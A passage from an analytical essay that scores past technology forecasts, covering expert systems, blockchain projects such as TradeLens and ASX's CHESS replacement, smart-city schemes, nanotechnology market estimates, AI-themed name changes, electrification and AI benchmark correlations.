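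The 440 is also far too low as a total. Time reported that the chemical company Du Pont alone had 200 systems and expected 2,000 by 1990. Harmon's newsletter estimated that American companies had several hundred large and mid-sized systems at the start of 1990, and several thousand small ones. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 systems at Du Pont, most of which were very small and built by one person.

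AI use was broad but shallow. The Commerce Department estimated that 70 to 80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree, but a company could qualify with a single $100 program. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins chose to visit companies likely to have interesting experience, and found that even the most advanced had only 8 to 12 systems in operation.

A few systems paid off enormously. DART, which the US military used to schedule the movement of troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War, reportedly saved more than the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in thirty years. The technology could therefore be worth far more than its sales. But the North American market for expert systems was only about $350 million in 1993. Even if every dollar had returned ten, the gain would have been about 0.05% of US GDP, far short of the industrial revolution in everyday work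 that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted.

### What survived under other names

Gill reports that a predicted $4 billion market proved smaller "by an order of magnitude", or roughly $400 million, which is consistent with the Commerce Department's figure of $350 million. Sales measure only part of the use, though. The department estimated that companies had developed about half of that $350 million worth of systems for themselves. Suppliers were also building AI into general software, so it was ceasing to be a separate product.

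Some of the change was only in the name. The core of an expert system is what programmers now call a rules engine, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Companies use these engines to apply business rules. Harmon predicted in 1990 that the term "expert systems" was about to disappear, and Johnson and colleagues had already noticed suppliers avoiding it because customers were tired of overselling.

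The expert systems that survived at Nokia were often used for features other than their expertise. Engineers still used RFT's graphical interface in 2002, as part of another company's circuit simulator, but without the design rules. A project-planning tool became a commercial product, but its users mostly scheduled by hand instead of using the automatic feature. Nurminen and colleagues had built these systems themselves and chose the most influential ones, so we can infer little from their survival rate about expert systems in general.

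The scoring rule therefore has to cover descendants of expert systems, such as business rules software. The prediction that companies would use software that applies a specialist's rules came true, but the prediction that suppliers would sell $4 billion of expert systems did not, and sales of business rules software decades later don't make it correct.

### How close the case is to present AI

The expert systems boom shares much with today's AI boom, including a promise to automate office work, a foreign rival, expensive special hardware and many young companies losing money. But the technology differs in the respect that matters most for capability. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) lists among the main limits of the first expert systems that they could not learn from experience and suited only models of limited size. It took 50 person-years to make XCON good at one job at one company,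 and its rules were no use for diagnosing disease. More computing power made it faster but did not add to its knowledge.

Developers train today's AI models on data, and one model can do thousands of different tasks. More data and computing power have made the models better at those tasks without anyone writing rules for each. So the limits that expert systems reached are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do. The research predictions of the 1950s and 1960s are a closer comparison because they concerned general intelligence.

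The evidence on adoption carries over better. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) used an incident database and a survey of practitioners to examine AI systems that organisations had abandoned. Practitioners mostly reported several causes at once, and the most frequent included organisational problems, development difficulties, and shortages of money or skills. That list resembles Gill's, although the technology is very different. But the study covered only abandoned systems, so it can't show whether the abandonment rate has risen or fallen since 1992.

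Some of Gill's causes may matter less now. A company that rents a general model from a supplier doesn't lose its system when one knowledge engineer resigns, and it can often get a better model without rebuilding everything. The bank would face the same difficulty today, because its obstacle was the reorganisation, not the software. A third is a reasonable starting estimate for how many of a particular set of AI systems companies will still be using five years after installing them, with a wide margin because it comes from one study of one generation of software. The figure doesn't help in judging claims about what the systems will be able to do.

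## Blockchain and smart cities, scored

Most of the expert systems Gill traced fell out of use, even though a company that bought one had only itself to reorganise. Blockchain and smart cities required more coordination, because separately managed shipping lines, banks, utilities or city departments had to move to one system at about the same time.

Suppose ten organisations must all join for a system to work, and each has an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each can use the technology alone, about eight of the ten will use it. Real organisations watch one another, which can raise the chance that all ten join if each one that joins encourages the next, or lower it if each waits for the others to go first.

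### What a shared ledger does

A ledger is a record of who owns what, and usually one trusted organisation keeps it. On a blockchain, every participating computer can hold a copy. When someone proposes an entry, the computers check it against the rules, for example that the sender owns what they are sending, and collect the valid entries into a block. Each block includes a short code calculated from the contents of the block before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next block no longer matches and the other participants can reject the altered copy. Anyone can take part in Bitcoin, while a corporate blockchain usually admits only named members. In both cases, participants can check that nobody has changed an entry, but not that it was true when it was recorded. For example, they can't tell from the ledger that a clerk recorded a container of gravel as coffee.

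### Ten per cent of world output

On average, respondents to the Deep Shift survey expected blockchains to store 10% of world GDP by 2027. The Forum's starting point was bitcoin, which it valued at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of world GDP, according to CoinDesk's *World Economic Forum Survey Projects Blockchain 'Tipping Point' by 2023*. That value was several times too high. A bitcoin cost around $250 for much of 2015 and about 14 million existed, for a total of roughly $3.5 billion.

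The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $131.9 trillion in 2027, so about $13.2 trillion would have to be on blockchains next year for the forecast to come true. The Forum's baseline counted the whole value of bitcoin, so the comparable measure today is the total value of crypto-assets. That was $1.88 trillion on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Capitalization Falls 2.84% to $1.88 Trillion* (2026).

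Two narrower totals come closer to what the Forum hoped for. The first is for stablecoins, which are crypto-assets whose issuers aim to keep their price equal to that of an ordinary currency, nearly always the dollar. Stablecoins totalled $283.6 billion in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). The second is for tokenised assets, which are claims recorded on a blockchain to something that exists outside it, such as a government bond or a fund. These totalled $46.3 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Leads the $46.3 Billion Tokenized Real-World Asset Market* (2026).

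| What is counted | Value | Share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the forecast | $12.6 trillion | 10% |
| All crypto-assets, including stablecoins | $1.88 trillion | 1.5% |
| Stablecoins | $284 billion | 0.2% |
| Tokenised real-world assets | $46 billion | 0.04% |

Even on the most generous measure, the total would have to rise sevenfold by the end of 2027. That measure is also a poor guide to use, since 55% of it is bitcoin. ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026) reports that bitcoin's price fell 23% in November alone, and that a US government warning about threats to encryption helped unsettle the market further. The price fall lowered the total without a matching fall in the use of blockchains for records. The benefits the Forum listed included better property records in poorer countries and contracts that execute themselves. The tokenised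 assets in the last row come closest to these, but their total would have to rise about 270-fold.

The forecast became more definite as people repeated it. Justice Canada's *More than Money*, a list that software compiled from other documents, says that 10% of global GDP "will be stored" on a blockchain by 2027. In the survey, 2027 was only an average that excluded everyone who answered "never". One sentence in the list forecasts that investment in blockchain would reach $300 billion within four years and also puts the market for digital transactions at $9.5 billion, apparently without anyone having compared the two numbers.

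### Gartner's and PwC's trillions

In October 2017, Unlock Blockchain (2017) reported Gartner's forecast that blockchain would add $176 billion of business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. That implies growth of about 78% a year between 2025 and 2030. Gartner (2019) repeated both numbers in a July press release. In an October release, Gartner (2019) kept the $3.1 trillion but said half of it would come by 2025. That is about $1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the July figure for 2025.

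In 2017 Gartner expected the competing blockchain platforms to consolidate by 2020, with a few front runners. By July 2019 it saw no industry consensus on what the product was or who it was for, and expected no dominant platform within five years. A technology whose value comes from everyone sharing a ledger should be worth less when nobody can agree on one, but the multitrillion-dollar forecast did not change.

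A scorer can't check Gartner's 2025 figure for "business value added by blockchain" because nobody publishes a count of it. Gartner's *Blockchain Technology* makes a more specific claim that is easier to judge, that by 2023 blockchain would support the movement and tracking of $2 trillion of goods and services a year. World exports of goods and services were about $31 trillion in 2023, so the forecast was equal to about a fifteenth of them. The largest blockchain tracking project in shipping closed early that year.

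Customer interest was also weak throughout. Between 2016 and 2021, an average of 45% of chief information officers said their organisation had no interest in blockchain, according to Gartner (2022).

PwC's *Blockchain technologies could boost the global economy US$1.76 trillion by 2030* (2020) makes a similar forecast and attributes $962 billion of the total, or 55%, to tracking and tracing products. PwC also expected companies to adopt blockchain at scale across the world economy by 2025. The 2030 figure cannot be checked yet, but the adoption expected by 2025 did not happen. Tracking and tracing, the largest part of the total, is the use that TradeLens tried to establish.

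### TradeLens

In 2014, the Danish shipping company Maersk followed a refrigerated shipment from East Africa to Europe and found that it involved nearly 30 people and organisations, who exchanged more than 200 messages and documents. A shared ledger seemed well suited to this problem. Maersk and IBM announced a joint venture in January 2018 and named the platform TradeLens that August. It was meant to give shipping lines, ports, customs offices and freight forwarders the same record of each container.

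The announcement quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that removing barriers in international supply chains could raise world trade by nearly 15%. That estimate covered all such barriers, not only the paperwork that a platform could digitise.

TradeLens needed Maersk's rivals to join, but they were reluctant to put their data on a platform that Maersk partly owned, as Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive said publicly in 2018. Maersk and IBM dropped the joint-venture structure that year, and by 2019 four of the other five largest container lines had agreed to take part. The fifth, China's COSCO, backed a competing network. TradeLens got further than most projects of its kind, signing up lines that carried more than half of the world's container cargo.

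On 29 November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would shut down TradeLens by the end of March 2023. Maersk said that the platform worked, but that the industry as a whole had never cooperated enough to make the business commercially viable. Neither company published what it had spent.

That explanation is convenient for Maersk because it puts the blame on others. But the platform ran for four years, which fits that explanation and doesn't fit a technical failure. Signing up was also easy for a shipping line compared with rebuilding its booking and documents around a new system. A scorer who counted members in 2019 would have recorded a success.

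### The Australian settlement system

Settlement is the step after a share trade in which the buyer gets the shares and the seller gets the money. The Australian stock exchange operator ASX has used a system called CHESS for this since 1994. In 2016 it chose the American start-up Digital Asset to work on a successor, and in December 2017 it announced that the successor would use a distributed ledger. The new system would have been the first of its kind at a major exchange.

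ASX first planned to switch over in late 2020 or early 2021. It then moved the date to April 2022, then to April 2023, and then to late 2024. In November 2022, twelve days before the TradeLens announcement, it stopped the project and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million before tax. The consultancy Accenture had reviewed the work and found that the design had serious problems and the software was only about 63% complete. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the markets regulator, sued ASX in 2024 over a February 2022 statement that the project was progressing well.

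Unlike Maersk, ASX didn't have to win over its competitors. It was the only company clearing Australian share trades, and brokers would have had to connect to whatever it built. So the project can't have failed mainly because many organisations had to agree. Part of the trouble was that ASX wanted the ledger to do much more than the old system, for a market that couldn't stop trading while engineers fixed problems.

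ASX still needed to replace CHESS, and it knew more about distributed ledgers than almost any other exchange. In November 2023 it chose a conventional product from the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services instead of a distributed ledger, with delivery in two stages ending in 2029.

### What reviews of the pilots found

Two famous failures don't show how often blockchain projects fail, but the broader reviews are not encouraging either. In 2018, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who worked in international development, looked up 43 blockchain projects in their field. They found many press releases and white papers, but no documented evidence of the results the projects were supposed to have achieved. They contacted several of the companies behind the projects and learned little more. This lack of evidence is weaker than evidence of failure, especially since most of the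 projects were young.

In 2017 three consultants at Deloitte, Jesus Leal Trujillo, Steve Fromhart and Val Srinivas, examined more than 86,000 blockchain projects on GitHub. Only 8% were still active, meaning updated in the previous six months, though the share was 15% for projects started by organisations. Many GitHub projects on any subject are experiments that their owners soon drop, so the low share is partly unrelated to blockchain. In the same period, Deloitte's *Blockchain* called 2017 "the realm of the Blockchain" and cited the Forum's survey as support.

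The World Economic Forum's *Building Value with Blockchain* (2019) used 79 projects and a survey of 550 people to build a checklist for deciding whether to invest, so it does not report a success rate. It advised companies to check whether they needed a blockchain at all, since a blockchain is one option among several and some organisations should not choose it. Only four years earlier, the Forum had published a forecast that a tenth of the world economy would be recorded on blockchains.

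### The smart-city market

Consultancies published forecasts for smart cities in 2013 that all pointed to 2020:

| Forecaster | Size of the market in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Pike Research | $20 billion |
| Arup, for the British government | $408 billion |
| Frost & Sullivan | About $1.5 trillion |

The largest forecast is about 75 times the smallest, mostly because the forecasters counted different things. Pike Research counted technology that cities would buy, while Frost & Sullivan included large parts of health care, energy, buildings and education.

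In February 2020, just before the pandemic, the research firm IDC estimated that spending on smart-city programmes would reach nearly $124 billion that year. Compared with that figure, Frost & Sullivan's forecast was about twelve times too high, Arup's was more than three times too high, and Pike Research's was six times too low. Averaging these errors would mix different definitions of the smart-city market. A forecast of that market can't be judged without first listing the products it includes, and IDC's estimate uses its own list.

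### Songdo, Toronto and India

Songdo is a district of the South Korean city of Incheon, built on land reclaimed from the sea. The American developer Gale International and the construction arm of the Korean steelmaker POSCO planned its business district at a cost of more than $35 billion, with Cisco supplying the network. The developers expected about 65,000 residents and 300,000 workers by the mid-2010s. Pipes would suck household rubbish straight to a processing plant, and one control room would use sensors to manage traffic, energy and security.

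Songdo opened in 2009. When the BBC visited in 2013, tenants occupied less than 20% of the commercial office space. Incheon kept building, and by the mid-2020s more than 200,000 people lived in the wider Songdo area, which is much larger than the original business district. The new town gave them modern flats, parks, good schools and an airport across the bridge. The rubbish pipes work, but there is little evidence that people chose Songdo for its sensors. No other big city has copied the whole design.

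Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had a harder time in Toronto. In October 2017 it won the right to plan Quayside, a 12-acre lakefront site, and committed US$50 million to the planning. It proposed combining heated pavements, robot deliveries, timber towers and sensors in public spaces into one system. Its plan, published in June 2019, ran to about 1,500 pages and covered 190 acres. The company promised 44,000 jobs and C$14.2 billion a year of extra output by 2040.

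Sidewalk Labs' plan needed approval from Waterfront Toronto, a public agency that answers to the city, the province and the federal government. It also needed public money for a tram line and new rules on data. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in October 2018, after learning that other companies might not have to strip personal details from what the sensors collected. In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to return to 12 acres and gave up its proposed data trust. It withdrew in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The pandemic was a real reason, but the agency had already rejected the part of the plan that made it a smart city on a large scale. In 2022 the agency chose other developers, who proposed more than 4,300 homes on the site and no network of sensors.

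India's Smart Cities Mission was much larger. The government launched it in June 2015 and picked 100 cities in rounds from January 2016 to June 2018. Each city had five years to improve one district and add at least one digital service for the whole city. The mission's guidelines stated that there was no universally accepted definition of a smart city.

The government extended the deadline to June 2023, then June 2024, and finally March 2025. By May 2025 the housing ministry counted about 7,550 of 8,070 projects as finished, or 94%. That is a good result for public works on this scale, but the 94% is measured against a revised list. The cities had originally proposed 5,151 projects worth about 2.05 trillion rupees, then dropped some and added others, ending with a longer list worth about 1.64 trillion. The finished projects were worth 1.51 trillion, or 74% of the original sum, before allowing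 for inflation.

| Measure of completion | Share |
|---|---|
| Finished projects, out of the final list | 94% |
| Value finished, out of the final list | 92% |
| Value finished, out of the original proposals | 74% |
| Cities that finished everything by their first deadline | Close to none |

Much of the money went on roads, water pipes, sewers and parks, which improve people's lives but which cities were building before anyone called them smart. The most recognisably "smart" part is the command centre, a control room that combines camera feeds and data from city services. All 100 cities now have one. Having one shows that a city bought the equipment, but it is weak evidence that the police, the bus company and the water board make decisions differently because of it.

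### Which parts spread

The successful parts of both bundles tended to be ones that a single organisation could adopt for its own reasons. An American electricity company can replace its customers' meters without asking other companies. US utilities had about 52 million smart meters in 2013 and 119 million in 2022, or 72% of all electricity meters. Changing how traffic lights work also requires only the department that runs them. In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected nine junctions in Pittsburgh to software that adjusted the signals to the traffic, and reported that travel times through them fell by about 25%. This was a small trial run by the system's own developers, but Pittsburgh later extended the system.

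Stablecoins needed only an issuer and customers who already traded crypto-assets and wanted something that behaved like a dollar. Nobody had to persuade a bank. They remain close to that first use. Dollar stablecoins make up 99% of the total and account for 70% of the crypto trading on exchanges' own books, according to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's financial system watchdog (ESRB (2025)). The European Central Bank has found that people rarely use them for real transactions, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB warns of risks to financial stability posed by stablecoins*. Their supply shrank by $14.8 billion in November and is on course for its first yearly fall since 2023, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). Stablecoins have succeeded as a product but are not yet the new kind of money that Tapscott and Tapscott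 described.

Smart meters are a better test, because the same device needed different amounts of agreement in different countries. In Italy one company, Enel, ran most of the local grid and installed about 30 million smart meters between 2001 and 2006. Britain gave the job to competing energy suppliers, who had to share a new national communications network. The government wanted the work done by the end of 2020, but by March 2025 about two-thirds of British meters were smart.

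| Part | Who had to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smart meters in Italy | One grid company | About 30 million by 2006 |
| Smart meters in the US | Each utility alone | 72% of meters by 2022 |
| Command centres in India | Each city alone | All 100 cities |
| Stablecoins | An issuer and its customers | $284 billion in November 2026 |
| Smart meters in Britain | Competing suppliers with a shared network | About two-thirds, over four years late |
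| Quayside | A company and three governments | Cancelled in 2020 |
| TradeLens | Rival shipping lines, ports and customs offices | Closed in 2023 |
| Australian settlement | One exchange, with its brokers | Stopped in 2022 |

The last row goes against the pattern, and so does UPI, India's instant payment system, which started in 2016 and isn't a blockchain. It needed hundreds of banks to use one system, and by August 2025 people were making about 20 billion payments a month with it. A bank-owned body supervised by the central bank set the rules, and the government pushed hard for it. So a forecast that needs wide agreement is less likely to come true on time, unless someone has the authority to bring that agreement about.

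This table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone choosing its rows already knows how each case turned out. Another problem is that some of the successful parts are older than the bundle. Enel had finished installing its smart meters before IBM began talking about a "smarter planet", and Sydney had traffic signals that adjusted to demand in the 1970s. Both technologies spread because they paid for themselves, and probably would have spread without the smart-city label.

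### Early or wrong

People who still believe in these technologies usually say that the forecasts were early. Gartner's blockchain page describes a long "winter" and an "inevitable" spring to follow. Officials and financiers made much the same argument at a 2026 meeting of the European financial forum Eurofi. According to Eurofi's *Scaling tokenisation in the EU* (2026), the move to tokenised assets is inevitable, and one official thought it could speed up in 2026 or 2027. The official's reasons included clearer EU rules and the euro area central banks' decision to accept some assets issued on distributed ledgers as collateral from April 2026.

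The argument that a forecast was early has good precedents. Speech recognition arrived decades late, and Songdo did fill up with people. But "early" is a claim about dates, so it should come with a new date that a scorer can check like any other forecast.

Gartner's page predicted that blockchain would mature around 2025, which has passed. The total value of crypto-assets isn't making a delayed climb towards 10% of world output either. It was about $2 trillion in March 2022, or 1.9% of that year's output. It reached about $3.5 trillion, or 3%, in late 2025, and is now down to 1.5%. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have given a badly wrong forecast for a year later.

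Tokenised assets make a stronger case for the optimists. They rose from $8.4 billion at the start of 2024 to $45 billion in February 2026, more than doubling each year, according to the ECB's *Macroprudential Bulletin* (2026). At that pace they would reach 10% of world output in about 2034, seven years after the Forum's date. But the October total of $46.3 billion is only 3% above February's, a yearly growth rate of about 4.4%. The IMF expects world output to grow about as fast in dollars, so at the newer pace tokenised assets would never reach 10%. The two totals come from different sources and may cover different assets, and eight months is a short time. Still, the figures show a slowdown in 2026, which was supposed to be the year of acceleration.

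An organisation's actions after a project fails are better evidence about direction than growth rates. After its blockchain project failed, ASX bought conventional software. In February 2023, weeks before TradeLens closed, the largest container lines promised to move half of their bills of lading, the documents that prove who owns a cargo, to electronic form within five years, and all of them by 2030. They planned to use common data standards, which let each line keep its own system. Maersk was therefore right, though early, that shipping documents would become digital, and wrong that the industry needed one shared platform. If blockchain had only been early, ASX and the shipping lines should have waited and tried it again.

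## When grouping technologies misled forecasters and when it was justified

The shipping lines kept electronic documents and gave up the shared platform, although Maersk and IBM had sold the two together. Whether the parts of a bundled forecast can come apart like this depends on why the forecaster grouped them. There are four common reasons:

- **A shared label.** The parts have a name in common and little else.
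- **A shared input.** The parts all need the same thing, such as cheap sensors.
- **Parts that raise each other's value.** Electric cars are worth more where there are chargers, and chargers are worth more where there are electric cars.
- **A chain.** One part causes the next. Sensors produce data, managers act on the data, and the factory then makes more per hour.

The reason determines what a result for one part implies about the rest.

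| Reason for grouping | If one part fails | If one part succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | The others are about as likely as before | The others are about as likely as before |
| Shared input | The others are less likely, if the input was the problem | The others are more likely, because the input works |
| Parts that raise each other's value | The others lose some of their value | The others gain value |
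| Chain | Later parts fail unless something else causes them | The next part becomes possible |

A shared input makes extreme results more common without changing the average. Suppose sensors have a 60% chance of becoming cheap enough for five different uses, and each use then has an independent 50% chance of finding customers. Each use has a 30% chance overall, so a forecaster should expect an average of 1.5 successes. But the chance that all five fail is 42%, compared with 17% if the uses were fully independent. The chance that all five succeed is also higher, at 1.9% instead of 0.2%.

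When an outcome depends on a chain of steps, success at an early step is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the machines in a factory have a 90% chance of sending useful data, managers then have a 60% chance of acting on it, and output then has a 60% chance of rising. The chance of higher output is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32%. Once the data arrives, the chance of higher output rises only to 36%.

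### Umbrella terms

Researchers and funding agencies have motives for grouping technologies. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how a name such as "nanotechnology" comes to link many separate areas of research to a public goal. Scientists want funding, so they fit their proposals, and especially their vocabulary, to the political agenda. Officials want to fund science they can defend as useful. When both sides settle on the same phrase, it becomes an umbrella term, and programmes, research centres and journals grow up around it.

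Nanotechnology is work on structures measured in billionths of a metre. In the 1990s many scientists who did such work called it materials science or chemistry. President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and other countries hurried to match the American spending. Research institutes put the word in their names. According to figures that Rip and Voß cite, publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. In *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, Schummer observed that researchers in almost every science and engineering discipline were relabelling their newest work "nano", though they had little new in common.

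*What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011), written by a physicist who had worked in the field and advised one of its funders, found no evidence that the disciplines grouped as nanotechnology had merged or were likely to. The fine etching of computer chips had already transformed computing before the excitement about nanotechnology peaked, and self-assembling polymers were on sale in stain-resistant trousers. But molecular electronics, which aims to build circuits from single molecules, had a long record of overpromising, and its most impressive results turned out to be fraudulent.

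Jones thought the disciplines benefited from sharing a name, because those with products made those with only promises more credible and gained some glamour in return. A forecaster should not extend credibility in this way, because a successful fabric coating is no evidence that molecular computers will work.

An umbrella term can also keep attracting funding after projects under it fail. Rip and Voß cite research by Kornelia Konrad on the "information superhighway", a popular name in the early 1990s for the coming data networks. When projects under that name failed, governments and cities blamed particular circumstances and paid for more projects instead of reconsidering the promise. Continued funding is therefore weak evidence that a bundled forecast is coming true.

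### The trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

In 2000 a workshop of the US National Science Foundation estimated that the world nanotechnology market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015, according to Lab Manager. Critics challenged the estimate because nobody yet knew of products that used the technology. Later figures depended on what the analysts counted:

| Analyst | What the figure includes | Figure |
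|---|---|---|
| Cientifica, 2007 | The full price of products that contain nanotechnology, except semiconductors and electronics | $1.5 trillion forecast for 2015 |
| BCC Research, 2010 | Nanomaterials, and tools and devices for working at that scale | $26 billion forecast for 2015 |
| Lux Research | Revenue from "nano-enabled" products | More than $1 trillion in 2013 |

By Lux's count, reported in PCI Magazine, the workshop's forecast came true two years early, but it was almost 40 times too high compared with the $26 billion BCC projected under a narrower definition. BCC's figure was also a forecast, but BCC put actual 2009 sales at $11.6 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony*.

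IndustryWeek's *Nano-Growth* (2007) explains the gap between market estimates with a $100 drug that contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Cientifica's method counts the full $100 toward the market, while counting only the material adds ten cents. Cientifica also expected $1.2 trillion, or 80% of its total, to come from medicines and health care. The $1.2 trillion is roughly what the world spent on all medicines in 2015.

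Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* objected to adding up the whole value chain of every product with any connection to nanotechnology. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* defended broader measures because sales of materials capture only part of the economic effect. Both have a point. If a $100 drug works only because of ten cents' worth of particles, counting ten cents is too low, but if the particles merely improve the pill's coating, counting $100 is far too high. A fairer measure would be how much more people pay for the product because of the nanomaterial, which none of the three totals measures.

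The claim also grew as others repeated it. Britain's research councils wrote that products incorporating nanotechnology would "contribute" $1 trillion to the global economy by 2015. But a product's full price is not nanotechnology's contribution, since most of a car's price would remain without the nanoparticles in its tyres. The workshop's forecast can't be fairly scored because it left the definition open.

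### Companies that changed their names

Investors have paid for labels too, and economists have measured how much using the abnormal return, which is a share's gain beyond the market's over the same days. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that took internet-style names in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*. According to the fund manager Lamont in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, the sample was 95 companies from 1998 and 1999, almost all of which traded outside the major exchanges.

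*The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues) compared 31 companies that took blockchain or cryptocurrency names between late 2015 and mid-2019 with 51 that changed their names in other ways. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) also studied companies that adopted such names.

| Study | Name change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
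| Cooper and colleagues | To a dotcom name | 74% over the ten days around the announcement |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | To a blockchain or crypto name | 32% after one day, 5% after 20 days |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | To any other name | 5.5% after one day, 0.03% after 20 days |
| Jain and Jain | To a name with "blockchain" or "bitcoin" | Positive for two months, negative after five |

The dotcom gain was about the same whether or not a company did much business on the internet, so investors were responding to the name. After the crash of 2000, companies that removed "dot.com" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days, according to Rau, one of the three economists. In the blockchain study, most of the companies had changed only their image, and their profits fell in the following quarter.

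Cooper and colleagues called the dotcom gain permanent, but the companies they studied had all changed names before the crash. The blockchain gains faded. Akyildirim and colleagues also described their premium as persistent, but after a quarter none of the renamed companies still had a statistically significant one. Company filings show a similar pattern. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019) examined the first time each US company mentioned blockchain in an 8-K, the form for reporting major events. When the filing described only a vague plan, shares rose in the surrounding week, then lost most of the gain within 30 days. Companies with only such plans made up 77% of those filing, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019).

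Akyildirim and colleagues also found that the renamed companies' shares began to move more with cryptocurrency prices and less with their own stock exchange. A shared label can make the shares of unrelated companies rise and fall together. Someone who sees them all crash may conclude that the technology has failed, when only investors' opinion of the label has changed.

Name changes are weak evidence of whether a technology will matter. The internet later transformed retailing and publishing, although many of the companies that took internet-related names did not. The samples also consist mostly of small companies, whose share prices jump easily.

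By April 2026 Lamont had found 33 companies on major US exchanges that had taken AI-themed names since 2023. As far as he knew, the ones he listed had not risen spectacularly in price. Then the shoe company Allbirds announced a move into AI and a new name, and its shares rose 582% in a day. *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (Axios, 2026) reported that its market value was still only $148 million and that one investment bank attributed the jump partly to how few shares were available to trade. By June the company had renamed itself again, as Smartbird, and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it had no customers or data centres, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026).

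Lamont considers such episodes a weak but useful sign of a bubble. In 1999 the behaviour of tiny internet stocks was a clue that investors were also overpaying for Cisco, a large and profitable company. This is a reason to doubt share prices as evidence for claims of transformative AI.

### Electricity in the factory

Grouping technologies can be justified when they all build on the same general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three conditions for such a technology in 1995: many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts its users to invent things of their own. Those inventions raise each other's value, so a forecaster who judged each one separately would underestimate their combined value.

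The economic historian Paul David described the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

David attributed the delay to how factories worked. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged.

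The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. One department could stop for repairs without halting the others. But this meant building a new factory, and an owner with a sound old one had little reason to scrap it. Expanding industries, which needed new plants anyway, tended to move first. David found that growth in these smaller motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

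A forecaster in 1900 who looked at the savings from replacing steam engines would have concluded that electricity mattered little to manufacturing. One who expected the bundled technologies to transform manufacturing by 1905 would have been right about the transformation but far too early. McKinsey found that slow adoption caused most of its error on the Internet of Things, and Gill found that managerial problems ended most short-lived expert systems. Both findings fit David's account.

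Precedents such as electrification don't prove that a group of technologies will eventually pay off, because a delayed payoff and no payoff look the same for years. Promoters can use electrification to excuse almost any disappointment, as Annunziata could have done for the industrial internet. Promoters also described nanotechnology as the next industrial revolution, and economists recognise general-purpose technologies much more easily in hindsight.

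Forecasters can test the comparison with electrification by looking at organisations that have already rebuilt around the technology. If the comparison is right, these organisations should be well ahead of those that only installed it. If they aren't, the missing reorganisation is a poor explanation for the missing gains. Forecasters should also specify what is still missing and who will supply it, because no evidence could disprove a claim as vague as "companies need time to adapt".

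### AI as a label and as an input

The name "AI" covers systems with little in common. A program that detects card fraud, one that steers a car and one that plays chess may share neither data nor code. For most of the field's history, success with one kind of system did little to improve the others. XCON's rules for configuring DEC's computer orders, for example, were useless for anything else.

General models are different, because improving one should raise its performance on most of its tasks. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, can be used to check this. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models tested on them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

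| Pairs of benchmarks | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.73 |
| In the same category | 0.79 |
| In different categories | 0.68 |

The last two rows show that the correlation between categories is close to the correlation within them. It would be far lower if a model's skill at mathematics had little to do with its skill at programming. Even so, a correlation of 0.68 means one ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in another (0.68² = 0.46).

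The correlations probably overstate how closely the skills of current models are linked. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks covering a long period give higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, but much less so within a single school class. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the skills have improved together over time, but weaker evidence that the best current model for programming will also be the best for mathematics.

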